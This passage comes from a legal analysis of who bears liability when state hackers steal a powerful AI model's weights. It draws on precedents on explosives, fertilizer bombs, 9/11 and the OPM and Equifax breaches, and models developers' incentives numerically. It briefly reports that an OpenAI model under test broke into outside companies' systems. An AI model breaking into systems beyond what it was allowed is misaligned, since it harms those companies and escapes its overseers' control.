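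The companies also argued that the thieves' crime was a superseding cause. The court disagreed, applying the same test it used in negligence cases. It reasoned that thieves who destroy a building to hide a theft are not so unusual, and that an explosion at the magazine was exactly the danger of storing explosives there. Matthews wrote that requiring the keeper to foresee the precise details would defeat the purpose of the rule.

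This reasoning also limits how far the case can help victims of weight theft. The explosives went off where the companies kept them. If the thieves had instead used the explosives from their first visit to blow up a bank, the court could not have relied on the danger of an explosion at the magazine, and it did not decide how such a case should come out. Stolen weights always do their damage away from where they were kept, so a claimant would have to persuade a judge that misuse by a thief is the danger that makes keeping them risky. That argument is reasonable, since stored weights cannot explode as stored explosives can, but the Alaskan judges did not have to consider it.

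### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

To extend strict liability beyond explosives, courts need a general test, and the American Law Institute has written three. The first Restatement (1938) applied strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, meaning those that are not in common usage and carry a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care cannot remove. Its commentary gave storing explosives as an example. The second Restatement (1977) used the term "abnormally dangerous" and listed six factors for judges to weigh, not all of which have to be present.

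| Factor in the second Restatement | Explosives near Anchorage | Weights of a very capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of risk | High | Unknown (4% to 10% a year in the running example) |
| Likely size of the harm | Great | Possibly far greater |
| Whether reasonable care can remove the risk | No | Not against states, on Anthropic's own account |
| Whether the activity is in common usage | No, since few people handle explosives | Few companies hold such weights, but many people use the models |
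| Whether the place is suitable | Arguable, since the government chose the site but the suburbs had grown | Hard to say, since a thief can attack from another continent |
| Whether the danger outweighs the value to the community | Yes, since the area did not live off explosives | Disputed |

The Alaskan court believed that the magazine would meet at least five of the six factors, but it refused to use them for explosives. The judges thought that weighing the degree of risk, the difficulty of removing it and the suitability of the place was too much like an inquiry into negligence. Justice Rabinowitz agreed with the result but preferred to use the six factors. Matthews noted less strict decisions on storage from Colorado and New Mexico, which made keepers of explosives strictly liable only if the site was unsuitable.

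The third Restatement returned to a two-part test, which may be the hardest for victims of weight theft to meet. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A developer would argue that the first part isn't met because spies who steal weights are not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan cites the same Restatement's comment that guns are dangerous when used improperly but selling them is not itself dangerous, and an Oregon decision that the danger must lie in the activity itself. Storing explosives passes this test easily because lightning or a stray spark can set them off without a crime. Storing weights may fail it if theft is the only way they can hurt anybody.

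### The fertilizer bombs

People who sell the ingredients of a bomb have done much better in court than people who store explosives. On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people (Kramer, *Explosives*, a US government report on the industry). Timothy McVeigh had bought 4,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate fertilizer under a false name from a farm cooperative in Kansas. He and Terry Nichols also stole blasting caps and seven cases of a commercial explosive, according to the federal appeals court that heard McVeigh's case (Tenth Circuit 1998).

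The victims sued over the fertilizer. They alleged that its manufacturer, ICI Explosives, had sold explosive-grade material as fertilizer and left out additives that would have stopped it from detonating. They also alleged that two people from ICI's corporate group had attended an industry symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker warned that someone could drive a 20-ton load of the material into a town.

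Chief Judge Russell (1996), in *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*, dismissed the victims' suit before any evidence was heard. He accepted that ICI could have foreseen a fertilizer bomb somewhere in the country, but did not think this was foreseeable enough to make the company liable. He reasoned that a company supplying farmers in McPherson, Kansas, had little reason to expect a mass murderer among the customers, and he held that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the deaths. He rejected the strict liability claim because Oklahoma had applied strict liability only to people who use explosives, while claims against makers and sellers fell under products liability. He heard only ICI's side on that point because the victims' lawyers had not responded to it.

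The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey had stronger facts when it sued three fertilizer manufacturers over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people. According to its complaint, Samuel Porter had patented a cheap method in 1968 for making ammonium nitrate fertilizer non-detonable by adding 5% to 10% of another fertilizer. Anyone could use the method for free from 1985. Several European countries had restricted the more dangerous products, and Peru had banned sales in 1992 after a long series of bombings. The trial judge said at a hearing that he could not believe a jury would deny the Port Authority compensation.

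He dismissed the case anyway, and the Third Circuit agreed with him in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999). The fertilizer was not explosive until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, and the manufacturers had no control over it once they had sold it. The judges thought it would be "grossly unfair" to hold the manufacturers liable for the bombing. They also relied on the Oklahoma City case, which the victims had by then lost on appeal.

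The most useful distinction between these cases and the one in Alaska is control. Until its explosives are stolen, a company that stores them can lock them up, post guards, move them or hold less. A seller can do none of this after the sale, and nearly all of its customers want the product for something harmless. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers is like the storage company, since its customers never hold the weights. Ramakrishnan observes that courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on sellers of dangerous things. That is therefore a stronger objection to strict liability for released models than for stolen ones.

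But if courts applied strict liability only to keepers, they would give developers an odd incentive to publish their weights. A developer that secured its weights but lost them to a spy would be liable for all the harm the spy did with them. If it had instead published the weights for anyone to download, it would look more like a seller, and might be liable only if publishing was negligent. A legislature that wanted strict liability for theft would therefore have to deal with publication as well.

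### Whether to keep a dangerous model at all

In negligence cases, courts consider how carefully someone did something, but seldom whether or how much they should have done it, which economists call the activity level. Shavell argues that only strict liability leads people to choose the right level. Ramakrishnan illustrates the argument with a truck driver who takes a long route to the shop because the scenery is nicer. Every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the detour negligent, so a careful driver ignores that risk. A driver who had to pay for every accident would take the scenic route only if the view was worth the added danger.

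A developer makes several decisions of this kind: whether to train a dangerous model, how many data centres should hold a copy, whether to send a copy to a partner, and how long to keep a model it no longer sells. Each copy gives a thief another target, even if the developer guards all of them well.

In the running example, suppose that the developer spends the $300 million and that nothing else it could afford would reduce the remaining 4% chance of theft. Outsiders still face an expected loss of $800 million a year. The developer makes a yearly profit of $600 million, after paying for security and allowing for its own expected losses from theft. Under negligence, it pays none of the outsiders' losses because it has been careful, so it keeps operating. Under full strict liability, it pays the whole $800 million, loses $200 million a year and stops operating.

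Whether it should stop depends on how much the model benefits people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients who recover because a scientist used the model to find a drug. Neither rule takes these outside benefits into account. If they come to $1 billion a year, continuing leaves society $800 million better off (600 + 1,000 − 800), and strict liability has closed down something worthwhile. If they come to only $100 million, society loses $100 million a year, and negligence has allowed something harmful to continue. Strict liability therefore leads to the better outcome when the outside benefits are below $200 million a year, and negligence does when they are higher.

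### The dispute over strict liability for AI

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for much the same reason as Shavell. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether a company followed well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built the system. He also likes that liability does not require anyone to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is.

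Two other legal scholars also defend strict liability. Renee Henson's 2024 article does so for catastrophic harm from AI models, treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) after an OpenAI model under test broke into several outside companies' systems. He compares advanced AI to blasting because both remain risky whatever precautions people take, and he thinks strict liability would spare judges from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

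Porcaro's proposal would need changes before it could help with stolen weights. He would hold the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it liable, but after a theft the thief could be both. He also concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, whereas much of the harm from hacking is financial.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability and defends negligence. He argues that negligence law can cover the decision to do something at all. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, nobody should play it there. Pennsylvania's highest court has likewise held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. Judges sometimes reject such claims without a trial, but he doubts they would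 do so if a developer had released a model it knew to be dangerous.

After a weight theft, victims could allege that the developer was careless to keep such a model on a connected network at all, knowing that it could not keep states out. This would largely remove the but-for problem, because the thief would have had no copy there to take. But the jury would have to weigh the whole value of the model against the risk. In the running example, where the outside benefits are $1 billion, the jury should find for the developer, and the victims would get nothing.

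His main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause while they keep only part of the benefit. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into someone's crypto wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft would make the model a worse teacher. He thinks something similar has probably happened with vaccines, where liability appears to have driven useful products off the market.

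Shavell and Weil reply that the government should subsidise the benefits and leave strict liability in place. In the running example, a subsidy of $1 billion a year would turn the developer's $200 million loss into an $800 million gain, so the developer would continue. If the outside benefits were only $100 million, a subsidy of that size would still leave the developer with a $100 million loss and it would stop, which is also the right result.

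Ramakrishnan gives three objections to subsidising developers. First, nobody could measure how much a technology with so many uses benefits outsiders. Second, a general subsidy, however large, would still leave a developer too cautious, because the developer would still lose money each time its model helped the wrong person. Only a subsidy for specific abilities in specific circumstances would fix that, and running it would take great expertise. Third, no legislature is likely to pass such a scheme soon, so judges should not act as though one existed.

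The first and third answers apply to weight theft as much as to anything else, but the second is much weaker there because it concerns how a model responds to its users. Liability that covered only theft would cost a developer nothing extra when the model taught someone to program. It would make the developer hold fewer copies or guard them better, and the public could still use the model. The objection still applies in part, because the developer might remove some dangerous abilities in case of a theft, or decide not to train the model.

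Ramakrishnan also doubts that the legal test will fit for long, because it gets harder to say that the activity is not in common usage as more developers build models with dangerous abilities. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If the blogger's view of GLM 5.3 is right, that has already happened. This would be only a limited obstacle for victims of weight theft, though, because the models most worth stealing are the few that are more capable than the free ones, and those would remain uncommon. The first Restatement similarly treated the use of explosives as uncommon because few people handle them, even though many construction projects need them.

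Drawing the line between dangerous and ordinary abilities is harder. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is an obvious candidate for strict liability, but Ramakrishnan asks what a court should do about one that merely finds flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software. He thinks judges could decide only by weighing risk against benefit, as they do in negligence. The Alaskan court objected that the six factors required the same kind of weighing, so it made every keeper of explosives strictly liable. A similar rule for dangerous models would be harder to apply, because judges can recognise dynamite far more easily than they can recognise a dangerous model.

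His last argument concerns harm so large that it would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the catastrophe. An advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Society would want the comprehensive programme. The developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so its own expected costs, in millions of dollars, look like this:

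| Programme | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court accepts the advanced programme | Negligence, if the court accepts only the comprehensive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence it chooses the advanced one if that is enough to escape liability, which supports Ramakrishnan's argument. But if the court demands the comprehensive programme, the developer stays with the basic one, because going bankrupt is cheaper than complying. If it had $40 billion to lose, it would choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability, and also under negligence if the court demanded it. Negligence therefore has a narrow advantage, which depends on there being a precaution that works. If the thief is a state that no affordable security would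 stop, a developer escapes liability under negligence without doing anything more.

Both sides mostly consider a developer that pays for all of the harm, but victims of weight theft are unlikely to recover that much. Suppose the developer in the running example expects to pay only a fraction r of the outside harm under strict liability. After the security spending, it would owe r times $800 million a year, and it would stay in business as long as r was below 75%. It would spend the money on security only if r was at least 20%. Between those figures, strict liability would lead the developer to improve its security without shutting it down. At 40%, for instance, the developer would pay $320 million a year and keep $280 million. But it would also stay in business if the outside benefits were only $100 million, when society would be better off if it stopped.

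## The World Trade Center attacks: liability for failing to stop a foreign attacker

American organisations have been sued before for failing to keep a foreign attacker out, as a developer could be if a state stole its weights. Terrorists attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and again in 2001, and both times victims sued the companies and public bodies in charge of security. The 1993 suits are good evidence of how a jury reacts to ignored warnings. After 2001, Congress intervened so quickly that no jury decided whether the airlines had been careless.

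### The bomb in the garage

On 26 February 1993, two men drove a rented van into the parking garage under the towers, left it on a ramp and lit a ten-minute fuse. The explosion killed six people and blew a crater six storeys deep. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public body that owned the complex, had received warnings about this danger for years:

- In 1984 its police superintendent reported that the parking areas were "highly susceptible to car bombings". London's police told its executive director that they were appalled to hear that the public could park under the towers.
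- In July 1985 an outside consultant called a bombing attempt "probable" and recommended searching vehicles.
- In November 1985 its own planning office described a driver leaving a time bomb in the public parking area, and recommended closing that area.
- In 1986 another consultant described a delivery truck full of explosives on one of the ramps.

The Port Authority rejected its planning office's advice within about a month, citing inconvenience and lost revenue. Closing the public parking area would have removed 400 of 2,000 spaces, and a former executive director later testified that the lost revenue would have been "inconsequential".

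The bombing led to suits by 648 people. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority negligent and assigned it 68% of the fault and the terrorists 32%. Writing for a New York appeals court in *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.*, Presiding Justice Lippman (2008) upheld the verdict. The Port Authority had argued that it had no duty to prepare for a car bomb because nothing comparable had happened at the complex before. Lippman answered that the law requires "notice, not history". The worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before an owner must act. On that view, victims of the first weight theft would not need to point to an earlier one.

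The Port Authority also wanted to show that the bombers would have carried out a similar attack at another time or place. Lippman rejected this too, reasoning that anyone can imagine a way around a precaution, so the excuse would free every landlord from taking precautions. A developer therefore could not escape liability by arguing that the spies would have stolen a rival's model instead. It would have a stronger defense if it could show that the same agency already had a second way to get the same file.

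New York's highest court overturned the verdict 4–3. Judge Jones (2011), in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig*, held that government bodies are immune from suits over how they choose to use their police, and that the Port Authority, which has its own police force, had made such a choice. It had concentrated on the crowded areas above ground, and a 1991 study had scored the garage at only 7 out of 350. Judge Ciparick, dissenting, thought that providing barriers and a staffed ticket booth was an ordinary landlord's job. NBC New York reported that the parties had already settled most of the roughly 200 claims, so the reversal came too late to affect most of the victims.

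A private developer could not claim this immunity, although a government laboratory that lost a copy of the weights during testing might. Without immunity, the Port Authority would have lost the case, mainly because the warnings were so specific. They identified the weak point, the method of attack and the remedy, which managers had rejected partly to protect revenue.

A public warning that state hackers are after AI models would help victims much less than an internal report that recommended taking the weights off a connected network, followed by a manager's reply that this would delay a launch. The public warning would show that the developer knew of the danger, and it would weaken the argument, which the government made in the anthrax case, that nobody had ever suffered such a crime. But a jury could not learn from it what the developer should have done.

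The Port Authority had commissioned most of the evidence against it. Jones worried that liability would discourage public bodies from investigating threats, much as Ramakrishnan worries that it will discourage AI companies from studying their risks. Lippman's rule somewhat reduces the incentive to avoid investigating, since it also covers dangers that an owner should have known about. But it is harder to prove that an owner should have known about a danger than to show that it commissioned a report on it.

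### Who pays the attacker's share

The jury blamed the landlord more than twice as much as the bombers. Lippman agreed that the bombers were far more wicked, but said that the jury also had to consider how much each side had contributed to the harm. The open garage had made the attack easy, and the bombers were not masterminds. The police caught several of them after one went back to the rental agency for his deposit. Lippman contrasted this with a case in which a subway clerk slept through an assault, and an appeals court found that the jury had assigned too much of the blame to the transit authority.

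If a top intelligence agency stole a developer's model weights, the developer could expect to bear less than 68% of the fault, since a jury would be less likely to think the developer had made the theft easy.

The percentages matter because victims can rarely collect from the attacker. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, a claimant can recover everything from any one wrongdoer, so a solvent defendant pays for those who can't or won't. Many states have replaced this rule, at least in part, with one that limits each defendant to its own share. In New York, a defendant at most 50% at fault usually pays only its own percentage of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, but can still owe all of the economic damages. The jury assigned the Port Authority 68% of the fault, which exceeded that threshold, as FindLaw's *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the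 1993 World Trade* explains, so it would have had to cover the bombers' share as well.

*The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) gives an example of how much a negligent defendant's liability can depend on whether damages are divided with an intentional wrongdoer. Teena Brandon reported a rape to the sheriff of Richardson County, Nebraska, who made no arrests, and within a week the rapists murdered Brandon. A trial judge found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages to the murderers. That left the county owing $17,361, including about $6,200 in economic damages. The state's supreme court reversed the division because Nebraska law did not allow a negligent defendant to split the damages with an intentional one.

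The American Law Institute sided with victims in its Restatement (Third) of Torts on apportionment, published in 2000. Under section 14, someone who is liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The reasoning resembles that of section 449, in that a crime should not reduce what someone owes for failing in a duty to prevent it. Section 14 fits weight theft well, although a developer might argue that the specific risk was theft by a state, not an attack by a criminal group that later obtained a copy.

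Bublick found that most courts still refused to divide fault between careless and intentional defendants, but that a growing minority did so. The Colorado Supreme Court joined the minority in 2000, over three dissents. The Washington Supreme Court went further in *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), holding that negligent defendants do not share liability for the part of the harm caused by intentional acts. This could matter for stolen weights because Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres hold other companies' models, are based in Washington.

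In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a defendant can be held liable for all of a victim's economic damages but only for its own share of the non-economic damages. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the fault for an assault outside a bar to the attacker and 20% to the bar, and an appeals court let the bar pay only its own share of the non-economic damages. If an attacker used a stolen model to disable a hospital, the hospital could seek its whole repair bill from the developer, but an injured patient could recover only the developer's share of the damages for pain.

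In the running example, suppose the developer would have to pay 40% of the harm to outsiders if it also had to cover the thief's share. If it paid only its own share of all damages, and a jury assigned it 68% of the fault, the recovery fraction would drop to about 27%, still above the 20% needed to justify the security spending. If the jury assigned it 32% of the fault, the fraction would drop to about 13%, and the developer would not spend the money.

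### The hijacked airliners

On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed two airliners into the towers, one into the Pentagon and one into a field in Pennsylvania. The airlines accepted that they owed a duty of care to the people on board, but denied owing one to anyone on the ground. Boeing, which had made all four planes, faced claims over the two that crashed at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania. It denied any duty to prevent hijackers from using them as weapons.

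Judge Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claims in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). New York judges decide whether a duty exists by weighing several questions of policy, and he thought that all of them favoured the victims on the ground:

- The public reasonably expected airport screening to protect people below the planes as well as those on them.
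- The claimants were numerous, but they were a limited group who had suffered injury, death or property damage.
- Liability would not be unlimited, because claimants had to prove fault and Congress had capped what the airlines could owe.
- The airlines and their security contractors were in the best position to keep hijackers off the planes.
- Courts had already held airlines liable to people on the ground after ordinary crashes.

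Congress capped the airlines' liability to protect them, but the court treated the cap as a reason to hold that they owed a duty at all. If a developer successfully lobbied for a cap on its liability for weight theft, courts might likewise become more willing to hold it liable up to that amount.

The airlines also argued that nobody had ever flown a hijacked airliner into a building. Hellerstein replied that the exact method did not have to be predictable, since hijacked planes may crash and kill people on the ground. For similar reasons, he let plaintiffs go ahead with claims that Boeing had designed the cockpit doors badly, except for some that Virginia law did not permit.

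Judge Hellerstein was only deciding whether the cases could proceed, so he had to assume that the victims' allegations were true. FindLaw's *Judge Hellerstein's Ruling on the September 11 Suits* called his analysis superficial and argued that New York law gave good reasons to dismiss the claims of the victims on the ground.

The most useful precedent for an AI developer may be a 1985 ruling that Boeing cited without success in the September 11 litigation. In 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and victims' families sued Boeing over the plane's navigation system. A federal court held that Boeing could not have foreseen that a state would break international conventions by destroying a passenger plane. Hellerstein found that this reasoning did not apply to the September 11 attacks because terrorists had often hijacked planes before.

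A developer would struggle to argue that theft by a state was unforeseeable, because the usual scale for weight security defines its top levels by the state attackers they should stop. It could more plausibly argue that it expected the state to use the model for spying, but not to shut down hospitals in peacetime in breach of international law. The victims would answer that harm of this general kind is why the weights are guarded so closely. They would probably win if the developer had described such attacks in its own risk reports. Otherwise, the developer would have a better argument than if the attacker had been an ordinary criminal.

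Hellerstein also limited the duty. The companies that leased the World Trade Center claimed that American Airlines had waited 21 minutes before telling federal authorities about the first hijacking, and that an earlier warning might have saved the second tower, which a United plane hit. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (S.D.N.Y. 2009), he held that American owed no duty to the victims of United's crash. He later held that United owed none over the collapse of a third building, 7 World Trade Center, according to Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7*. A developer that didn't disclose a break-in might likewise owe no duty to people harmed with a model that the same hackers later stole from a rival.

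### An act of war

The attacks covered lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead and mercury. Cedar & Washington, a property developer, had to pay to clean a nearby building. It sued the airlines and the owners and leaseholders of the World Trade Center under CERCLA, the federal hazardous waste law. CERCLA imposes strict liability, but exempts a defendant who proves that an act of war was the only cause of the pollution.

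In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2014), the Second Circuit held that the exemption applied even though no state had carried out the attacks. It did so partly because the President and Congress had treated the attacks as acts of war. The court also held that the hijackers were the only cause, because the attacks had "overwhelmed all other causes". Hurley reported in *Supreme Court Rejects September 11 Environmental Appeal* that the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

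The court limited its ruling to CERCLA and distinguished the war clauses in insurance policies, which courts read narrowly against the insurer. The ruling also did not affect the negligence suits, so the attacks counted as an act of war under CERCLA even though under negligence law they were a hazard that the airlines should have foreseen.

A legislature that imposed strict liability for stolen weights might copy this exemption without much thought. Developers would then have a defence where victims most need strict liability, when a state has stolen the weights despite good security. A developer would still have to persuade a court that the theft was an act of war, which would be difficult because governments usually treat theft of secrets as espionage. But if the thief used the model to black out a city and the President called that an act of war, the President's statement could defeat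 the victims' claims. A statute could avoid this by leaving out the exemption or by stating that it does not cover theft.

### The rescue

Within eleven days of the attacks, Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also capped their liability for the attacks at the limits of their insurance, about $1.5 billion for each plane. Congress soon extended the cap to aircraft makers, airport operators and those with a property interest in the World Trade Center.

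The same Act created the Victim Compensation Fund, which used public money to pay injured people and the families of the dead. Claimants did not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they had to give up their right to sue the airlines. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, reported in 2004 that 97% of eligible families had chosen the fund. It paid about $7 billion, averaging roughly $2.1 million per death and $400,000 per injury.

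More than ninety claimants sued over deaths and injuries instead, and nearly all had settled by 2009, for about $500 million in total. Businesses and their insurers settled most of their property claims for $1.2 billion in 2010. Two later settlements, with the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald and the World Trade Center's leaseholders, added about $230 million. These payments total about 6% of the more than $30 billion claimants had sought, according to *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath*.

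The 6% figure is only a rough measure of the recovery fraction, because claimants often ask for more than they could prove, and the total leaves out losses that families gave up the right to sue over when they joined the fund. Still, it is well below the 20% that the developer in the running example needs to expect before it spends the $300 million.

The fund was probably good for most victims, who received money much sooner than they would have through the courts. For deterrence, it matters more whether a developer expects similar help. Suppose the developer in the running example would owe $8 billion after a theft, a recovery fraction of 40%, and has $1 billion of liability insurance. If Congress capped its liability at the insurance limit, the bill would fall from $8 billion to $1 billion. With a chance q of such a rescue, the developer expects to pay, in billions of dollars,

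8 − 7q

The security spending is worthwhile for the company only if it expects a bill of at least $4 billion, so it stops spending once q, the chance of rescue, exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. This assumes that its insurance premium fully reflects the quality of its security. If the premium doesn't, a smaller chance of rescue would be enough to make the company stop.

A cap at the insurance limit also gives companies a reason to buy less insurance. If the developer had $200 million of cover instead of $1 billion, it would stop spending once the chance of rescue exceeded about 51%.

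There is no good evidence that airlines neglected screening before 2001 because they expected a rescue. But AI developers know that Congress rescued the airlines after the attacks, and they could make a similar case for help. Congress feared that airlines would stop flying without insurance or credit. A frontier developer could argue that its collapse would give the lead in AI to the country that had just stolen its weights. Legislators might be less sympathetic if an earlier security review had told the company how to prevent the theft, or if the public could manage without its products more easily than without air travel.

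Congress could help victims without sparing the developer by creating a public fund that pays them quickly and then recovers the money from the developer, including any amount above its insurance. The 2001 Act partly did this by letting the government take over the claims of people it had compensated. But the cap limited what the government could recover, and the government does not appear to have sued the airlines. To preserve the developer's incentive to guard the weights, Congress would have to commit before a theft to recovering the money, and then resist pressure to excuse the developer afterwards.

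## Data breaches by foreign states: what the lawsuits recovered

Foreign states have repeatedly stolen personal records from American organisations, and the people affected have often sued those organisations. These suits resemble a claim over stolen weights more than the September 11 suits do, because a state's hackers copied files that the defendant should have guarded. In the five best-known cases, no defendant ultimately defeated the claims on the ground that the attacker was a state, but most victims received a few dollars or nothing.

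### Who was behind the attacks

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources agency and keeps background checks on people who apply for security clearances. Anthem was a health insurer, Equifax compiles credit histories, and Sony Pictures makes films. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks, and the hackers who broke into it mainly targeted its customers.

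| Target | Attacker, and who said so | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| OPM (2014) | China, the "leading suspect" according to the US intelligence chief | 22.1 million people |
| Sony Pictures (2014) | North Korea, according to the FBI | About 47,000 people whose Social Security numbers leaked |
| Anthem (2014–15) | Probably a foreign government, according to investigators for state insurance regulators, who did not say which | 79 million people |
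| Equifax (2017) | China's military, according to a US indictment | 147 million people |
| SolarWinds (2019–20) | Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the US government | Up to 18,000 customers |

Officials took very different amounts of time to name the attackers. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack within a month. The Equifax indictment came in February 2020, four weeks after a judge had approved the consumers' settlement, so the company could hardly have relied on it in its defence. A developer might likewise have to fight or settle a suit before any government says who stole its weights.

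### Whether spies commit identity theft

A federal court can hear a claim only if the claimant has standing. The claimant must show a concrete injury, or a substantial risk of one, that can be traced to the defendant and that a court could remedy. Many victims of a data breach have not lost any money yet, so defendants usually challenge their standing first. Appeals courts have disagreed over whether a higher risk of identity theft is enough for standing, according to a Lawfare article on the OPM case.

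The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argued that its attackers were not ordinary criminals and had no interest in opening credit cards in civil servants' names. The trial judge largely agreed, citing news articles and congressional reports that pointed to China, and dismissed the suits in 2017.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, revived the main claims by two votes to one in *In re: U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019). The majority held that the trial judge should not have relied on her own guess about who the attacker was, since neither complaint had named one. It added that a hacker can be both a spy and a thief, and that fraudsters had already used several claimants' details. For example, someone had taken out two loans totaling $6,400 in the names of Kelly Flynn and her husband.

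Judge Williams dissented. He thought espionage was such an obvious explanation that the claimants had to give some reason to doubt it. He found it implausible that a state would spend months on a risky operation against the US government partly to make purchases through someone's Best Buy account. The Justice Department quoted his dissent when it asked for a rehearing, according to Nextgov's *Trump Administration Seeks to Quash Lawsuit Over OPM Hack* (2019), but the ruling stood.

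Williams was probably right about the hackers' main aim. But the majority had to decide only whether the claimants' version was plausible, before anyone had produced evidence, and some state hackers also steal for profit.

The bigger problem for victims was that the Privacy Act, under which they sued OPM, compensates only proven financial losses, so it offered them little for the harm that spies do cause. One claimant said the FBI had told her that the Islamic State had obtained her information, and that she feared for her family's safety. The Act would not compensate her for that fear, or for being blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service unless the blackmail cost her money.

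In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court made it harder to sue for damages over a risk of harm. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that a lender would see the false alert. Such a risk can justify asking for a court order to prevent the harm, but it does not by itself justify damages. Lower courts have since allowed some claims by breach victims. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), a federal appeals court counted the time a victim spent guarding against a real risk of misuse as an injury.

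With stolen weights, standing would matter mostly between the theft and the first attack. A hospital that attackers have shut down using a stolen model has an obvious injury, but one that has only heard about the theft can't get damages for being at risk. If it spends $1 million on stronger defences, then to recover that money it must show that the danger was substantial enough to justify the cost, because the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that people cannot create standing by spending money on a hypothetical threat. The developer might therefore pay nothing towards precautions that its own failure had made sensible.

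### Blaming a powerful attacker

OPM's argument about spies failed, though it brought the agency closer than the other four defendants to avoiding liability because of the attacker's identity. Its causation argument also failed. The D.C. Circuit held that OPM could be legally responsible if its conduct created a foreseeable risk that hackers would cause harm, which is close to the reasoning of section 449 of the Restatement.

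Defendants can also argue that no reasonable defence would have kept a state out. Sony could cite a senior FBI official, who told the Senate in December 2014 that the malware used against the company would probably have got past 90% of the defences in private industry. In *Corona v. Sony Pictures Entertainment* (2015), a federal judge in Los Angeles still let employees proceed with a negligence claim. The employees alleged that Sony had neglected its security despite earlier attacks, and the judge had to assume at that stage that this was true.

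The argument would have been much weaker for OPM. As with the Port Authority's garage, the most damaging evidence came from the defendant's own files. OPM's inspector general reported serious weaknesses every year from 2007 to 2013, and the audits found basic faults such as slow software updates and no requirement for a second proof of identity at login. In 2014, 11 of the 21 systems due for a security review had not passed one, and the inspector general advised OPM to shut them down, but OPM kept them running. A Privacy Act claim requires a wilful violation, meaning something worse than gross negligence, and the D.C. Circuit thought that carrying on after such warnings could qualify.

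Equifax still had not fixed a publicly known security flaw more than two months after a patch became available. Mary Frantz, a cybersecurity expert whom the judge quoted in *In re: Equifax Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), thought the attack would probably have failed if the company had met industry standards in 2017.

Anthem paid $115 million, although the regulators' investigators found that it had taken reasonable measures before the breach. That makes its case the hardest to explain as punishment for carelessness. It may have settled because a trial over 79 million people's records was too risky, however good its security was.

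None of these suits reached trial, so no judge or jury decided whether better security would have stopped the attackers. A developer that lost its weights through a server it forgot to update would be in much the same position as OPM or Equifax. If a state instead used several zero-day flaws in a row, the developer could argue that better security would not have prevented the theft, a question these cases did not resolve.

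KeyPoint, a private firm that did background checks for OPM and whose login details the hackers had used to get in, also claimed to share the government's immunity from suit. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because the government had not told KeyPoint to adopt the poor security that exposed its logins. A developer that works for the Pentagon would probably fail with the same argument, unless officials had dictated the security arrangements that let the thief in.

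The same judges were much less willing to write security rules themselves. A union claimed that the Constitution obliged the government to protect its employees' data. The court answered that if it accepted this claim, it would have to decide questions such as whether the Constitution requires 256-bit encryption or only 128-bit. Negligence law only partly avoids that problem, since a jury still has to decide which precautions were reasonable.

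### SolarWinds and its customers

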